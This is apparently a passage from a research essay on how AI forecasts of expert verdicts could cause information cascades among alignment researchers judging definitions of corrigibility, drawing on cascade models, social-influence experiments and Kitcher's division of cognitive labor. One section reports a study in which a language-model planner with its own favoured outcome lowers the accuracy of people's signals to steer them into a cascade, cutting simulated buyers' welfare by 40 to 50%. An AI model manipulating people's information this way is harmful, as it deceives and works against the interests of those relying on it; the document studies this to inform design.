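A forecast can prevent the loss if it draws on judgments that people made alone. Suppose the predictor's operators collect private verdicts from three researchers with independent signals and announce the majority verdict. That verdict is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 75.3% for late members of the queue. With 101 researchers, the majority is almost always right. Later readers may still ignore their own signals, which makes this a cascade, but the operators gathered the evidence before anybody could copy.

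Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compare these arrangements in an example with three people whose signals are right 90% of the time. If the first two judge separately and the third sees both verdicts, the third is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the second sees the first's verdict before judging, the third's error rate rises to 6.4%. The third person sees two verdicts either way, but in the second arrangement the second person rejects whenever the first does, whatever his own signal.

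A mediocre forecast can also do harm if it comes first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the theory, discusses a public signal only slightly more accurate than one person's private signal. Suppose the operators release a verdict forecast before anyone has judged D, and the side it favours is right 71% of the time. Asha's own evidence is right only 70% of the time, so she follows the forecast even when the two conflict, and everyone after her does the same. She and Ben are each one percentage point more likely to be right than they would have been without the forecast. But later researchers are right only 71% of the time, when they could have reached 75.3%, because no private signal ever affects a verdict.

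The problem is worse if the forecast is built on the public verdicts of researchers who have already herded. Suppose the first ten researchers all accepted D. A predictor that treated these as ten independent judgments would multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times and report a probability above 99.9%. The correct figure is still 75.3%, because the last eight researchers copied the first two.

A good Bayesian predictor with data on who had seen which verdicts would discount the copies and answer a truth query with 75.3%. The same predictor's verdict forecast should give a 100% chance that every remaining researcher will accept D, because in this model they all will. Ignoring the copying would make that forecast less accurate, so the two answers differ without either being wrong.

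Discounting the copies corrects overconfidence, but it doesn't restore the judgments that nobody recorded. Haddadan and Gao describe a rational person who recognizes that a run of identical reports is mostly copying and filters out the redundant ones. The remaining reports still favor the crowd's choice by two, so she follows the crowd anyway. Similarly, the best possible predictor can calculate that the field's agreement is worth two signals or fewer, but it cannot recover what the other researchers would have concluded from their own evidence.

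The model assumes that people see verdicts without reasons, and this is the assumption that fits research least well. If everyone could see the earlier signals too, each new signal would add to the shared evidence even when its owner voted with the majority, and enough contrary signals would eventually change the majority's verdict. This is partly true of a field that publishes its arguments, and a predictor given those arguments has more information than a vote count provides. But a researcher who drops a half-formed doubt after reading a forecast that most experts will accept D probably won't write a paper about it. The published record will then lack the objections that people gave up because of the forecast.

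### Choosing what to reveal

The operators may not be able to repair the loss by choosing carefully what to release. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study a planner who observes every past choice and decides what to tell each new person about them. Private signals in their model are occasionally very strong, so the crowd eventually settles on the right answer, but the expected number of people who choose wrongly along the way can be infinite. For the signals they study, if that number is infinite without a planner, it stays infinite under any disclosure policy.

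A planner who decides how precise people's information should be faces a trade-off that also applies to a predictor. Precise information helps the person who receives it, but she then relies on it so heavily that her choice reveals little about her own evidence. Vaguer information makes her choice reveal more, but she is more likely to be wrong. Paying people to go against the crowd can solve the problem. Actual spending can be arbitrarily small, but the planner must be able to keep offering substantial payments without limit. The formal result assumes infinitely many people, so it doesn't carry over directly to alignment. It does suggest that collecting people's judgments before they read a forecast will achieve more than adjusting the forecast's release, since learning would be efficient if everyone could see all the private evidence.

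The number of possible answers also matters. The classic examples have two, but a definition might be too strict, about right or too loose. Suppose researchers can vote only to keep D, which is correct if D is about right, or to revise it, which is correct otherwise. Chen (2026) analyses a problem with this structure in *Herding with Multiple States* and finds that starting beliefs can determine whether a group learns the truth. If the group initially considers the two outer possibilities equally likely, it can get stuck on the option that is correct in both. With almost any other starting beliefs that don't cause immediate herding, it learns the truth. With only two possible answers and finitely many options, starting beliefs don't affect whether the group learns the truth, as long as they rule out neither answer.

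In a related example with normally distributed noise, Chen adds a third option that is best only in one of the outer cases, and the group then learns the truth whatever its starting beliefs. For definition D, this would mean letting researchers vote specifically to tighten it. If the noise has a different distribution, the group can still herd on a wrong answer.

Adding a badly chosen third option can lose even more information. In a version that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe in their survey, people try to choose a number close to the true value, which is 0 or 1, and their penalty is the square of their error. If the choices are 0, ½ and 1, someone whose signal is 70% reliable picks ½ whatever the signal says, so her choice reveals nothing. If she could report any probability, she would report 70% or 30%, and everyone could infer her signal. A survey of alignment researchers that offered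 only "accept", "reject" and "undecided" might lose a good deal of evidence this way.

The operators discussed so far have no stake in the answer. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner, possibly a large language model, that controls how accurate each person's private signal is. People also see one another's choices. The planner can't lie or cherry-pick, everyone can see how accurate it made each signal, and it has no information that the public lacks. The planner's goal may be for people to choose correctly, or to choose one particular option regardless of the truth.

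A planner of the second kind sometimes does best by making signals less accurate. Suppose public belief in its favoured option is 65% and private signals would normally be 70% accurate. An unfavourable signal would then change the next person's choice. If the planner cuts the accuracy to just under 65%, no signal can outweigh public belief, and a cascade starts towards the favoured option. A planner that wants both current and later people to be right instead provides a perfectly accurate signal when public belief is near even, if the cost isn't too high. As public belief strengthens, it provides just enough accuracy for each person's choice to keep depending on her own evidence, until the cost is no longer worthwhile.

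Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations with language models as the planner and as people deciding whether to buy a car. When the car was bad and the planner wanted it sold, the planner reduced the buyers' total welfare by 40 to 50%. The simulations included no human subjects, so the size of the effect may not carry over to researchers. The simulated buyers also overreacted to evidence against their prior beliefs, which made them slower to enter a cascade than ideal reasoners.

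The Scientist AI design would rule out the biased planner's motive if it works as intended. But a developer who favours one definition could get a similar result, without telling readers anything false, by supplying weak summaries of the arguments alongside an accurate forecast of the field's verdict. Readers would then have little reason to depart from the forecast.

### Whether a cascade about a definition would break

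The main objection to this account is that cascades are fragile. Ideal reasoners know that a cascade rests on the evidence of one or two people, however many have joined it since. In our example, belief in D stays at 75.3% even after a thousand acceptances. If somebody then publishes a contrary result that is only 65% reliable, which is weaker than any one researcher's private evidence, belief falls to 62%. An unfavourable private signal would now lower the next researcher's belief to 41%, so her verdict depends on her own evidence again and gives others new information.

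Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much a few public signals help. If private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the probability that a correct cascade is in progress at the thousandth person is 0.81. An average of one public signal among the thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. They also describe 84 growers in a New Mexico village where hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

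The growers could test the corn by eating it, but the public evidence about a definition is mostly further argument, and someone has to judge whether each new argument is any good. If readers take that judgment from a forecast too, the argument may never count as contrary evidence. At a rate of ten public signals per thousand people, a field with only a few dozen people working on corrigibility might also produce less than one.

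A cascade's fragility also depends on people knowing how little evidence supports the consensus. Someone who counts ten copied acceptances as ten independent judgments puts the odds on D at nearly 4,800 to 1. One contrary argument that is 70% reliable still leaves them above 2,000 to 1, and they would need ten such arguments to return to even odds. A verdict forecast of 95% acceptance encourages this mistake because it doesn't show how many people judged for themselves. Cascades that would be brittle among ideal reasoners can therefore be very stable among people who double-count. Reputational pressure also stabilizes them, since dissent hurts a researcher's reputation more as the majority grows.

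A better reason for optimism is that conceptual fields don't usually look as if they have cascaded. The persistent disagreements that Carlsmith describes would be unlikely if everyone copied the first two people who spoke. Philosophers may trust their own arguments more than the model assumes. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in their survey that mild overconfidence can improve a group's decisions, because overconfident people act on their own signals and so reveal them. Haddadan and Gao find that adding very few "stubborn" participants, who report only their own signals, helps a group identify the top items in a ranking. But this independence developed before researchers could get a forecast of their colleagues' verdicts in seconds, and it might not survive if those forecasts were usually right.

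The field's protection also depends on how often someone finds decisive evidence. Noguchi and colleagues show that open observation can outperform separate judgment when conclusive signals are common enough and ordinary ones are weak. A lone dissent from a long consensus then carries a lot of weight, because people can infer that the dissenter had very strong evidence. This could happen with a precise claim about D, such as that no agent satisfying D ever disables its off switch, because a single counterexample would refute it. But a lone objector who argues that D doesn't capture what corrigibility ought to mean may have no way to show that she isn't merely stubborn.

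## How far people move toward a judgment they are shown

In the cascade model, ideal reasoners ignore their own evidence after hearing two matching verdicts. Real people might follow others more or less readily, which affects how much damage a verdict forecast could do. In most experiments on social influence, the experimenter shows participants a judgment, so the experiments test whether people move toward it (premise 2) but not whether they would look at it before judging for themselves (premise 1).

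### Guessing games with known odds

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the cascade model into a game. The experimenters used one of two urns without revealing which, and each participant privately saw a draw from it. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made them rational.

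Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants in 13 experiments where people could follow either their own signal or other participants' choices. When participants would have done best to follow others against their own signal, they did so only 44% of the time. The average participant gave up her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. In an earlier working paper, Weizsäcker (2008) reported that participants in these situations earned 53% of what they could have, barely better than if they had chosen at random.

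Part of the stubbornness these figures show came from the method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the value of each choice from the experimental records, including how often each urn happened to come up, whereas the participants had been told the real odds. If only a dozen people faced a particular sequence of guesses, chance could make the worse choice look better. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors tested the method on theoretical players who had correct expectations and made occasional mistakes. When these players should have followed others, they made the better choice 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at 61%.

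With the true odds and a slightly larger dataset, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that people followed others 60% of the time when they should have, and earned 87% of what was available. They still did better when their own signal was the best guide, following it 92% of the time. They became more likely than not to abandon their signal when the chance that it was wrong reached 61%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same team found hardly any bias, but *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016) again found that people gave their private information too much weight. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

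Even a small bias of this kind would delay a cascade. In the earlier example, Carla should have accepted definition D because there was a 56.7% chance that it was adequate. At those odds, the typical participant in these experiments would more often than not have followed their own unfavourable signal and rejected it. If Carla had done the same, her verdict would have given the fourth researcher new information.

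People may have good reasons for keeping their own view. Hanson suggests in *The Wisdom Of Others* that copying others signals a lack of confidence in one's own information and analysis. This would matter more to a researcher who wants a reputation for original thought than to someone guessing between urns for small sums. But reputation can also push people toward the majority, as Scharfstein and Stein argued.

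On conceptual questions, such as how to define corrigibility, a researcher doesn't know how reliable her own judgment is, whereas participants in the urn games knew how reliable their draws were because the experimenter had told them what was in the urns. If she suspects her judgment isn't very reliable, she has good reason to defer far more than anyone in these experiments did.

### Estimates that drift together

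When people estimate a quantity, they can move part of the way toward others' estimates. This is closer to Case A, where each person shifts some fraction of the distance to the forecast. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, gave 144 people simple estimation tasks and let them revise their answers after seeing others' estimates. A control group revised without this information. The average of many independent estimates is often very accurate because their errors cancel out, but even mild social influence undermined this effect.

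Lorenz and colleagues describe three kinds of harm. First, the estimates became less diverse, while the group's collective error did not improve. Second, the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. For example, if the true figure is 750 and a group's guesses narrow from a range of 200 to 900 to a range of 400 to 760, an outsider who uses the range as a guide will look for the answer in the wrong place. Third, the participants became more confident as their estimates converged, although they were no more accurate.

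The growth in confidence is the most worrying result for verdict forecasts, because the recovery in Case A depends on people who keep judging for themselves. Someone who has become sure of her answer because others agree with it is less likely to reconsider.

These findings don't establish that influence always hurts. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the results of an earlier experiment, and concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether influence is good or bad overall, because its effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group was to begin with. Nobody can measure the accuracy of definitions of corrigibility the way an experimenter can measure the accuracy of answers to factual questions, so a field would have trouble finding out whether influence was helping it.

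Incentives also affect how far people move toward others' judgments. In *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), participants estimated quantities in groups, and the researchers paid them for either their own accuracy or the group's. Seeing others' answers made the crowd less accurate, by an amount that depended on the payment scheme, and paying people for their own accuracy made them conform more. This is a problem for research fields, because careers mostly reward individuals for being right and seldom for contributing an independent error that cancels someone else's.

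Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied forecasts made outside the laboratory on Estimize, a site where users predict company earnings. They tracked how much public information users viewed before making a forecast. Users who viewed more gave less weight to their private information. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because some useful private information never entered it. Users chose how much to view, so this pattern alone couldn't prove cause and effect. Da and Huang therefore worked with the site to hide this information for randomly selected stocks and users, and the independent forecasts again produced a better consensus.

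This is also some of the best evidence for premise 1, because the users could have forecast alone and many chose to look first. Looking helped them individually, so they have little reason to stop. But they can see how well they did when companies announce their earnings on a known date, whereas a researcher who relies on a verdict forecast gets no such correction.

### Songs, papers and head starts

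Other people's choices may also affect what researchers read and work on, before anyone reaches a verdict. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the standard test of this kind of influence, the Music Lab experiments. The experimenters set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The experimenters randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

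The independent listeners' downloads are a record of what people would have chosen without influence, which a research field usually lacks. This record plays the same role as the no-forecast baseline. Popular songs got a larger share of downloads in all eight social worlds than among the independent listeners, and unpopular songs got a smaller share. The worlds also differed from one another, so a song could succeed in one and fail in another. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

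The second experiment is relevant to the design of forecasting tools, whose operators would also have to choose a layout. Sorting rival definitions by forecast support would probably influence readers more than listing them in random order with the same figures.

The early leads in those experiments arose by chance. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, deliberately created false leads by inverting the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The study had 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity was self-fulfilling and became real. But the market as a whole did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs eventually recovered. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its eventual popularity.

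After a mistaken forecast about several rival definitions, an excellent one might similarly recover while the middling ones stayed where the forecast had put them. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what is best instead. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, which shrinks the false lead, and the superior option can climb from a small minority into first place. This requires enough people who can tell which option is better without help. People can tell whether they like a song after a few minutes, but judging a definition of corrigibility takes much longer and may leave them unsure.

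Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the Music Lab design to research papers, with AI agents in place of people. Each of 1,000 agents received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and picked the ones it would read in full, with no minimum or maximum. Every agent was a separate run of the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no memory of the other runs. In five communities of 100 agents, the agents chose independently. In five others, they chose one after another, and each saw how many earlier members of its community had picked each paper.

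| Outcome | Independent communities | Communities that saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers picked per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers picked at least once, all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers picked at least once, average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Papers that received 80% of a community's picks | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Average difference between two communities | 0.073 | 0.106 |

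The Gini coefficient measures how unequally picks are spread across papers, from 0 if every paper gets the same number to nearly 1 if a few papers get them all. All five communities that saw earlier choices had a higher Gini coefficient than any independent community. The last row gives the share of one community's picks that would have to move to other papers to match another community's distribution.

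Shorter reading lists could explain some of these differences, because agents that pick fewer papers will probably miss more. Chupilkin tested this by randomly discarding picks until every community had the same total. The gap in the Gini coefficient hardly changed, but the gap in variation between communities shrank by more than a third, leaving values of 0.087 and 0.107.

The visible counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already shared. Papers ranked in nearly the same order whether or not agents could see the counts, with a correlation of 0.953. Early chance differences in popularity also had some lasting effect. If a paper was ten percentage points ahead of its expected popularity among the first ten agents in a community, it stayed about three points ahead among the other 90 when agents could see the counts, and only 0.2 points ahead when they couldn't.

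Chupilkin then tested the effect of a head start directly, using 20 papers that between 10% and 70% of the independent agents had picked. He set up ten pairs of new communities with ten agents each. In one community of each pair, a random half of the 20 papers began with a displayed count of five earlier picks, and the other half began at zero. In the other community, he reversed the counts. Agents picked a paper 60% of the time when it had a head start and 14.45% of the time when it didn't, a difference of 45.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90). The advantage did not fade over the ten agents.

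That is a very large effect for five invented picks, though the comparison may overstate what a head start would do for a single paper. Whenever one paper lacked a head start, ten of its rivals had one, and some of the gap may come from agents passing over papers with zero picks. Choosing papers of middling appeal also made the effect larger, just as the closest questions in Case B are the easiest to flip.

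The larger limitation is that all 1,000 agents were the same model. If that model tends to treat a count as a recommendation, every agent will share the tendency, and there may be no minority that resists the counts and starts a recovery. The confidence interval describes only how much the result would vary if the same model ran again, and a different model or a group of economists might respond quite differently. The agents also didn't have to spend time reading the papers they picked. Nobody measured the papers' quality, so the experiment can't show whether the agents that saw counts chose worse ones. Their choices correlated only modestly with citations (0.243, against 0.288 for the independent agents) and hardly at all with downloads.

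So the 45 points are poor evidence of how far human researchers would move, although the Music Lab experiment also found more inequality and more variation between groups in people. They are much better evidence of what could happen if researchers hand their reading lists to copies of one model and show each copy what the others chose.

### Experts who have already formed a view

Teenagers choosing songs have less knowledge and less at stake than scientists judging research. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, ran an experiment with 277 faculty members at US medical schools who were reviewing early-stage research proposals. The reviewers scored the proposals alone, then saw made-up scores attributed to other anonymous reviewers and could revise their own. The invented scores contained no evidence about the proposals, so any movement toward them was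 a mistake, though an understandable one.

Among the experts, women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than everyone else. Reviewers who started with a very low score seldom raised it. If alignment researchers behave the same way, w is an average over people who differ a lot, and established researchers will be overrepresented among those whose judgments stay independent. An early rejection may also be harder to undo than an early acceptance.

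Disagreements about AI risk look much harder to shift. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 "skeptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the 11 "concerned" participants were experts in the field. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, discussed the question online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

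The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's drop closed a fifth of the original gap in percentage points, but only about 5% of it in log-odds, a scale on which a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments in the project were not the reason for their updates. The project had no comparison group that spent those eight weeks apart, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

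Poor communication doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments for AI risk but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. No such demonstration is available for conceptual questions, which suggests that established views on them could be at least as hard to shift.

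This is the strongest evidence here against premise 2, and it comes from a topic close to alignment. But the institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly. They had reached their views long before the project began, and each had a group of peers who agreed with her. Our researcher is judging a new definition and may have no settled view. People in her position could move further, and they might see a forecast before they have thought of any reasons to resist it.

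### A vote and a forecast of a vote

Almost all of these experiments showed participants what other people had supposedly concluded or chosen. People may respond differently to a verdict forecast, which predicts what others will conclude.

Opinion polls lie in between, because they summarize a population's current views and often serve as predictions. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) told survey respondents how much public support a policy had and varied the figure. Some respondents moved toward the majority position. This experiment is the closest match to a released percentage of expected support, but most respondents had probably thought little about the policies, and none had a professional reputation that depended on the answer.

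*Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making* (Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen, 2017) reports an experiment in which 40 participants played 180 rounds of a game, inflating a virtual balloon for real money at the risk that it would burst. From time to time they read a short message, presented as a forecast, about a possible change in the odds. The messages changed how much risk they took and how much they earned, and these effects lasted although the odds never systematically changed. So a baseless forecast can influence behaviour for some time, even when people see the outcome after every round. But the messages were about the game, not about what other players would decide, and the sample was small.

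A forecast could move researchers more than a vote count does. The predictor may draw on every paper on the subject, so a researcher could reasonably treat its forecast as a summary of arguments she hasn't seen. She may also see the forecast before anyone has voted, when there are no dissenters to encourage her to disagree. Researchers who conform to protect their reputations would find it more useful than a list of early votes. But votes come from colleagues whose judgment she knows and can question, while the machine's forecast is a percentage without reasons. She may dismiss it as a guess about other people.

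One result from the Forecasting Research Institute favours the larger effect. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about how their own views would change was whether their peers would change theirs. A verdict forecast answers that kind of question in advance. Someone who has kept her view through 80 hours of argument from the other side might still begin to doubt it if a predictor she trusted showed that most of her own side would soon switch. However, the participants were only estimating how they would react, and people often misjudge that.

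### An experiment with two forecasts

No published experiment seems to have shown alignment researchers a forecast of their own field's verdict and then measured what they concluded. A simple experiment would give researchers a definition they haven't seen before and a forecast of how many experts will accept it. A randomly chosen half would see a forecast of majority support, and the other half would see a forecast of minority support. Each researcher would then accept or reject the definition in private.

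In the threshold example, Case B, the acceptance rates of the two groups differ by exactly w, whatever the baseline. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[v_1(1-v_1)+v_0(1-v_0)\big]}{w^2}$$

people in each group, where v₁ and v₀ are the two acceptance rates. With s = 0.45 and w = 0.3, the rates are 61.5% and 31.5%, and n is about 40. If w is 0.1, n rises to about 390, so the whole experiment needs nearly 800 people. A deference share of 0.1 is still just enough to flip the verdict in that example, so an experiment with 80 participants could easily miss an effect that matters.

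If researchers respond in proportion to the forecast, as in Case A, the difference between the groups is w multiplied by the gap between the two forecasts. With forecasts of 38% and 62% and w = 0.3, the difference is only 7.2 points, and detecting it takes about 750 people per group. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would reduce that to about 120. But a 7.2-point difference could also come from a Case B field where w is 0.072, and the two fields would have very different futures. To tell them apart, the experimenters could add forecasts of 48% and 52%, which produce almost the same result in Case A but account for nearly all of the change in Case B. Another group that sees no forecast would provide the baseline and show whether anyone reacts against the prediction.

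The forecasts should also be honest, partly because participants who suspect deception will ignore them and alignment researchers are likely to discover it. If two predictors disagree about a definition, the experimenters can show each participant one of the two forecasts at random and say truthfully where it came from. This limits the experiment to disagreements the predictors actually have.

Asking each person about many items would reduce the number of people needed. If 40 researchers each judged 20 items, the experiment would collect 800 verdicts, about enough for w = 0.1 if the verdicts were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because some people defer more than others, and the result would describe those 40 people better than it described the field. There also aren't 20 serious definitions of corrigibility to ask about. The experiment could instead use the 951 critiques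 that experts have already rated, with those ratings as the baseline, although scoring a critique takes less thought than deciding whether to base a year's work on a definition.

The participants would also talk to one another. Suppose 30% of each group hear about the other group's forecast, see that the two conflict, and judge for themselves. In the threshold example with w = 0.3, the measured difference falls from 30 points to 21, and the experiment needs about 85 people per group instead of 40. The experimenters could limit this by giving everyone in the same organization the same forecast, but colleagues tend to think alike, so each additional person from one organization adds less information.

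## How a shared forecast narrows the spread of research

Premise 4 is about what researchers work on, which can differ from what they believe. A field could agree that definition D is probably adequate while some of its members develop a rival. A mistaken consensus would then do much less damage. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, explains why sensible researchers may fail to divide their work this way.

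Kitcher, a philosopher of science, imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's new chemistry. The evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and then an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist backs the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides at once. No individual has made a mistake, but with the evidence so evenly balanced, the community would have done better to keep chemists working on both theories.

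A chemist can believe one theory and work on the other. But Kitcher points out that someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has little reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false, unless she considers what her colleagues are already doing.

### How 100 researchers should divide

Suppose 100 researchers want to make AI systems corrigible and can choose between two approaches. If n of them work on the first and m on the second, the chances of success are

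$$P_1 = 0.6\,(1-e^{-n/20}), \qquad P_2 = 0.4\,(1-e^{-m/20}).$$

With unlimited staff, the first approach would succeed 60% of the time and the second 40%. Each person added to an approach helps less than the one before. Kitcher uses functions of this shape, though he assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. In this example the approaches succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂).

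| Researchers on the first approach | Researchers on the second | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.657 |
| 63 | 37 | 0.718 |
| 58 | 42 | 0.719 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.716 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.397 |

The best split of researchers between the two approaches is 58 to 42, and an even split is almost as good. If everyone works on the first approach, one researcher who switches to the second lowers the first's chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points and gives the second a nearly 2% chance. But if each researcher only asks which approach is more likely to work, they all stay on the first.

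Kitcher suggests that ambition can fix this. Suppose there is a prize for each approach that succeeds, and everyone working on that approach has an equal chance of winning it. A researcher who wants the prize will avoid a crowded approach. In this example, ambitious researchers settle at 63 and 37, which is very close to the best split even though none of them cares about the field's success.

### A forecast as advice on where to work

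Suppose the predictor's operators ask it what share of experts will judge the first approach more promising. If the experts know the true chances, nearly all of them will choose the first, so a forecast of 95% could be perfectly accurate and still be bad advice about where to work.

Some researchers may join the predicted winner, as in Case B. If the field starts with 63 people on the first approach and 37 on the second, a deference share of 0.3 moves it to about 74 and 26 and lowers the chance of success from 0.718 to 0.706. A deference share of 0.9 leaves only about four people on the second approach and lowers the chance to 0.62.

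Even a researcher who wants the best split for the field can go wrong, if she mistakes the head count for a degree of confidence. For two approaches whose chances with unlimited staff are p₁ and p₂, the best number to put on the first is

$$n = \frac{N}{2} + 10\,\ln\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)},$$

where N is the size of the field. The true values of 0.6 and 0.4 give 58. If she reads the forecast as a 95% chance for the first approach and 5% for the second, the formula gives 109, which is more people than the field has. She concludes that everyone should work on the first approach, and the real chance of success drops to 0.60.

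Ambition may not draw researchers to the second approach, even though a forecast of 95% suggests that it will be uncrowded. Kitcher's mechanism relies on credit going to whoever turns out to be right, but when no experiment settles a question, credit depends largely on the field's own verdict. Suppose a success on the second approach would be recognized only 5% of the time. The first person to switch would then have about a 0.1% chance of the prize, against nearly 0.6% if she stayed, so nobody would switch.

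Scientists seem to favour ideas that they think are likely to be true. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own recent papers. In a statistical model of their willingness to adopt an idea, its probability of being true had a coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.12 for its novelty. Scientists may not pursue the ideas they say they would adopt, and nobody told these scientists what their colleagues would think. But if a forecast makes an approach look more likely to be right, this preference would draw researchers towards it.

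The example also shows that deference must be fairly strong to do much harm. A deference share of 0.3 lowered the field's chance of success by only about one percentage point. Most of the damage comes when the last few people leave the second approach, because the first ten researchers there add six points and the next 40 add only six more. The gain from splitting also depends on the two approaches failing for different reasons. If both rest on the same mistaken assumption, splitting helps much less.

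In a small field, concentration can be the right choice. With 16 or fewer researchers, the same formula assigns all of them to the first approach. Kitcher also considers methods that progress slowly until enough people join. Suppose each approach needs 20 people to reach its full potential, and ten people achieve half of it. A field of 20 then has a 60% chance of success if everyone works on the first approach, but only 44% if it splits evenly. Only a few dozen people may be working on corrigibility, so a forecast that led them all to one approach could do some good if that approach was the better one.

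Kitcher's example of continental drift shows the risk. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. The geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway. In 1930, an accurate forecast of expert opinion would have predicted that experts would reject the theory, and would have given du Toit's younger colleagues another reason to work on something else.

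### When less communication helps

Kitcher's researchers know how promising each approach is. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Kevin Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study a community that has to find this out from experiments. He found that, in some contexts, scientists are more reliable as a group when they know less about one another's results.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. A doctor who tries the new treatment on ten patients has about a 17% chance of seeing four or fewer recover. If she alone sees the result, she may go back to the old treatment while others continue to test the new one. If every doctor sees it early on, they may all abandon the new treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. Limited communication keeps several approaches in use for a time, so evidence for the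 better one can accumulate. But it also slows learning, since Zollman also found a robust trade-off between how reliable a community is and how quickly it learns.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that this benefit disappears under many of the model's settings. According to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they concluded that it arises only for "hard" problems, where scientists struggle to tell which option is better. Problems are more likely to be hard when the options are nearly equal or data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities.

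Conceptual questions are hard in roughly this sense, so the effect is more plausible for definitions of corrigibility than for most of science. But Zollman's scientists share experimental data, and a community that restricts data loses something valuable. A verdict forecast mostly repackages opinions, so a field could do without it and still circulate every argument and result. The case against restricting communication is therefore weaker for forecasts.

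Who follows the forecast may also matter. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated "followers", who are drawn to approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks", who avoid them. Mavericks made the followers around them more productive, and a mixture of the two worked best in many areas of research. If a forecast turned a few mavericks into followers, the field could therefore lose some of the other followers' productivity as well as the mavericks' own work.

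### The same advice for everyone

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, come closer to the situation of a field that consults a single predictor. They simulate 100 research teams that can ask an AI system for advice on method. Each team's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular assumption or tool. Its quality is the average of 20 contributions:

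$$f(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\big(d_i;\,S(d_i)\big).$$

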